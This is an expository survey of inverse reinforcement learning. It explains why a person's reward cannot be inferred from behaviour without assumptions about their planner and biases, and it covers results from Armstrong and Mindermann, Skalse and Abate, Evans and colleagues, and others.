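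The same ambiguity exists for every policy π and every reward function, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns π fits π whatever the reward is. New environments can narrow down the reward if an observer knows the planner, but not if the planner is also unknown, because π already covers every situation the person could face.

An assistant that acts on its guess may do a great deal of harm. Write V for the value of a policy under R, and Reg for its regret. Replacing R by −R turns every value into its negative, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. For any policy π that the assistant follows,

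$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

because π's own value cancels out. The right-hand side is the most that any policy could lose under R, so π must lose at least half of it under either R or −R. If the assistant has to decide whether to buy the smoker cigarettes, a wrong guess loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whichever reward is the true one, and no rule has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann take this half-maximal bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) on corrupted rewards. It assumes that the assistant can't rule out any reward at all, so it mainly shows that some assumption about the planner is necessary.

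### Why a preference for short descriptions doesn't settle it

A learner can often escape results like this by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work here. They give three pairs that fit any policy π:

| Planner | Reward | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by rote |
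| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | She wanted everything she ever did, including each typing error |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | She hated everything she did and always chose the worst action |

All three are *degenerate*, in that they fit the behaviour without explaining any of it. They are also about as short as a fitting pair can be, for the same reason as in the equal-length result for rewards and policies. A few lines of code turn any fitting pair into π, and π into a degenerate pair, so for every pair (p, R) that fits,

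$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_2$$

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the constants depend only on the programming language.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, since it takes no longer to run than π itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long excludes all three pairs, but a learner could still use one degenerate pair in half of the situations and another in the rest, and so divide the length between planner and reward in any proportion.

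A further pair is more worrying, because it comes from the sensible explanation itself. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

so if the true pair fits, a pair with exactly the opposite reward also fits, and its description is longer by only two minus signs. An AI that chose the second pair would work against everything the person wants.

Two opposite rewards can sometimes explain the same behaviour, each with a sensible planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he does hold them. One reward is exactly the negative of the other, but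 calling is sensible under both explanations. Her behaviour in other hands might distinguish them. Seeing whether her reasoning uses the cards or Bob's manner might too, but that would require first knowing which parts of her brain represent the cards.

### What the proofs leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits, that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, and that negating a pair hardly changes its length. They only conjecture that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and failings, is much longer than the degenerate ones, and they call their arguments for this "mostly qualitative".

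One argument is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In experiments on anchoring, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account must give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently, and people who discuss a puzzle about gambles sometimes change their minds about which choice was reasonable. A sensible pair must therefore settle questions that the policy leaves open. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without finding one.

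These arguments show that the sensible pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than a description of the behaviour needs to be. Human behaviour is itself complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by computing what the person wants and then how she goes wrong. In that case even the degenerate pairs would contain the sensible pair, since they contain π. The constants would then matter a great deal, because a learner biased towards short descriptions usually halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits makes it about a million times less probable. We therefore can't predict which pair such a learner would choose if we know only that one is "about as short" as the other.

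Critics also object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and this split also has degenerate versions, such as initial conditions that list the entire history and laws that do nothing. One answer is that any split will do for prediction, whereas an AI has to act on the reward alone and so needs the right split. This answer is incomplete, because physicists need the right laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions. A stronger answer is that the universe probably follows simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting point, whereas it would be surprising if a brain contained a reward function and a separate planner. The simplest program for human behaviour may have many parts, none of which clearly represents what the person wants.

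Appealing to what people say about themselves doesn't solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour and π already contains it. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising" seems to be reporting which part of her behaviour is the mistake. But she may just want to be thought of as someone who exercises. That explanation could well be shorter, because it doesn't need a separate account of why she doesn't exercise. To treat her remark as sincere, a learner needs a rule about when people tell the truth about themselves.

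Armstrong and Mindermann call rules of this kind *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that no observation can supply. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest ones might be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data. In the smoking example, assuming that people are more often rational than perverse makes it more probable that she wants to smoke, although assuming that addiction is common weakens that conclusion.

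Finding the right planner and reward would still leave a problem. If a person's policy falls short of what is best for her, an AI that maximises her reward gains by taking decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as the darker side of an argument that robots shouldn't blindly obey irrational people. They add that their model doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

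### How a wrong model misreads people

Most IRL methods make the strong normative assumption that people are optimal apart from random errors. In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans collect ways in which this and similar assumptions go wrong. A learner may be wrong about what a person can do. If it models an impossible action as available to her, it may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid that action. It may also treat a reflex as a choice, for example when a pilot hits back at an attacker. The learner may also be wrong about what the person knows. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. Someone who takes a useless drug may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

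Their most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it has a reward of −1 on any day, and finishing it brings an unknown reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would write it on the first day or never, but Alice writes it on the last. Steinhardt and Evans ran an IRL method that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote it, the method attributed her whole sequence of choices to noise, and its final estimate of the reward was little higher than its starting estimate. A second version allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care about the paper.

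Long-term plans make such errors harder to detect. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal can predict every day, but if a small error spoils two predictions, it scores only 98%. A learner that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong values. Looking at finer details, such as which topics she studies, may favour the true explanation, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that it doesn't always. For years, language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure.

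### Which errors the standard models tolerate

These examples show that a wrong model can fail. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) establishes how wrong the three most common models can be before they fail. Let f be the mapping from rewards to policies that the learner assumes, and g the real one. The learner sees g(R) and returns some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumption tolerates the error if R′ is always equivalent to R, meaning either that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

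The assumption that people are optimal tolerates no error, even in the weaker sense. The Boltzmann-rational model finds the right optimal policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. But it gets the full ranking right only if its one error is in the number for how reliable people are. Suppose someone values coffee at 3, tea at 2 and water at 0, but out of habit picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The learner would correctly conclude that she likes coffee best, but wrongly conclude that she prefers water to tea. An assistant that relied on this would bring her water instead of tea when there was no coffee.

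The maximum causal entropy model falls between the other two. In the stronger sense, it tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness. None of the three models tolerates systematic errors like the smoker's, if she smokes on most days but wishes she didn't.

None of them tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics either. This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate showed that a small error in either can do a lot of damage, although they had supposed in 2022 that it would do little. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics,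 the learned reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one, which means that the two are almost unrelated.

The delivery robot shows how this can happen. Its true discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the learner assumes 0.91. The learner could then infer a reward that equals the true one plus 910 for entering the lobby and −1,000 for leaving it. This reward fits the robot's behaviour perfectly, because the two additions cancel at a discount factor of 0.91 (910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0). At the true factor of 0.9, however, they add a net reward of 10 for each visit. A robot that planned with this reward and the true discount factor would go in and out of the lobby for ever and never deliver the parcel.

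No reasonable method would choose such a reward without a reason. A limit on the size of rewards, or a penalty on non-zero ones, would exclude it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. In the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it doesn't affect which policy is best. A preference for compact rewards can therefore help with this kind of error, but not with an unknown planner.

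They also prove that two rewards can be almost opposites and still produce almost the same behaviour, in any model where behaviour varies smoothly with the reward. This can happen when someone is nearly indifferent. If the lobby penalty is 0.91, a Boltzmann-rational robot with α = 1 takes the corridors in 50.2% of runs, and if it is 0.89, in 49.8%. A tiny error in measuring these percentages reverses the apparent preference. Here the mistake reduces reward by only about 0.009 per run, but the loss could be larger if somebody used the inferred preference in a different building.

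### A more hopeful result, and its conditions

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first gives a negative result for actions that can vary continuously. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, she might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to act within a tiny interval around an observed action, but only if her reward has one particular form. They consider such people unlikely to exist.

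They then prove that under milder conditions the damage stays in proportion to the error. Let θ* be the true parameters of the reward and θ̃ the inferred ones. Then, on average over sets of demonstrations,

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

where KL measures how far the person's real action probabilities π* are from the assumed ones π̃, averaged over the situations she meets. If this holds, every improvement in the model of human behaviour tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

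The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this plausible-sounding condition fails. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For someone whose discount factor is 0.89 when the model assumes 0.9, with four actions and rewards of at most 1, their formula allows a KL of up to about 7.3. By comparison, the KL is only 1.4 between a person who always takes the same action and a model that gives all four actions equal probability.

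Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three small grid worlds, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the size of the bias. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward improved steadily, with no sudden failures, as the researchers changed the assumed model from a near-optimal player to one more like these people.

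But the learner had only one number to find, such as the position of the landing pad, and the simulated human was a policy cloned from the ten players' recordings. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Halving every reward changes the parameters a lot without affecting which policies are better, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. The proof also assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. The two groups' results are compatible, because a slightly wrong model does limited harm when the learner already knows the form of the reward and lacks only a few numbers, but can do great harm when almost any reward is possible.

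### Inferring the biases as well

Inferring the biases together with the reward can reduce the error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward after a delay of d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A person who discounts like this may change her mind as a temptation gets closer. Suppose k = 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, the doughnut counts for 1.5 and the meal for 1.67, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal, still two steps away, for 3.3, so she goes in. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this, while a *sophisticated* one does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

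Evans and colleagues' method computes a probability for each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise. In one test, someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a detour to reach the café. The method assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, because the detour suggested that she was avoiding temptation. A method without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise.

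People interpret such behaviour in similar ways. When 120 participants knew that the person in the example had accurate information and usually went to the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Other participants, who knew less about her, more often suggested that she didn't know about a nearer shop or preferred the one she went to. In the test with three trips, 54% of 50 participants thought she preferred the café. This is close to the method's 0.59, but with so few participants it is also compatible with an even split. The method could only be judged against human judgement, because the person was invented and had no real preferences to check.

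This approach requires researchers to list the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They used a neural network whose structure resembles the repeated calculation of Bellman's equation, so it could represent many ways of planning. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across many tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, so it could learn the planner from those. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but started the network as a near-optimal planner and then adjusted it to the data.

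The demonstrators were programs in random 14 by 14 mazes. There were six types (optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), each with and without random noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred rewards. The first column is for an exact planning calculation that allowed for no bias, and the others are for the network:

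| Demonstrator | Exact planner, no bias | Network assuming optimality | Network assuming random errors | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Naive | 96.1% | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Random noise only | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
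| Naive with noise | 47.7% | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Learning the planner gave the best results on average. But when the demonstrator had a bias and no noise, the exact planner did better than the learned one, even though it did not model the bias, because the harm from the network's approximations outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. In these mazes, a learner could also do well just by finding the most valuable square, which a biased demonstrator often reached anyway. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, agents will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

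They also removed the near-optimal start, so the network had to learn the planner and rewards together from scratch. The average fell to 2.6%. This agrees with the theorem, since without assuming that the demonstrator is fairly good at getting what it wants, the data couldn't distinguish its reward from the negative of that reward.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found, in *Human irrationality*, that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows the bias. In their example, a rational driver behind a slower car merges in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed. A driver who looks only a moment ahead starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes to go fast, and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so a learner who knows she is short-sighted can tell which she prefers.

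To test this more widely, Chan and colleagues changed one part of Bellman's equation at a time, for example lowering the discount factor to model short-sightedness or altering the probabilities of good outcomes to model optimism. They simulated the resulting behaviour in 20 random environments with ten states and 64 possible rewards, and calculated how much probability a learner with the correct model would give to the true reward. With 30 observed steps, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses was more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. Strong optimism was the most informative. However, researchers can't choose how biased people are, and many other strengths of bias made inference worse.

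The same bias does harm if the learner ignores it. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated a systematically biased person as making only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had observed nothing. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming random errors, so studying human biases is useful in practice even if no model of them will ever be exact. But studying them doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a bias.

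### Several imperfect demonstrators, and people who learn

Researchers have recently looked for weaker assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on psychologists' models of inverse planning to estimate a person's biases from their behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. It finds the rewards compatible with each demonstrator and keeps those compatible with all of them.

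The delivery robot shows why this can help. Suppose one robot goes through the lobby, and we know its route is at most 1 worse than the best. The corridor route is better than the lobby route by 0.9c − 0.81, where c is the lobby penalty, so c can be at most 2.01. A second robot takes the corridors, and we know its route is at most 0.5 worse than the best, so c must be at least 0.34. Together the two robots confine c to a fairly narrow range, even though one of them must be taking the worse route unless the two routes are equally good. The calculation depends on knowing how far each robot might fall short, which is again an assumption about planners. The paper suggests the approach suits language models, whose training relies on many human raters with different levels of skill.

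Nearly all of these methods also assume that a person's policy stays the same while being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. Its assumptions are weaker than those of earlier work on such people, which required them to be optimal apart from noise or to learn in a particular greedy way. This matters because people are often new to what they are doing. For example, a trainee cook who burns the rice in her first week but not in her fourth has probably wanted to make the same meal throughout.
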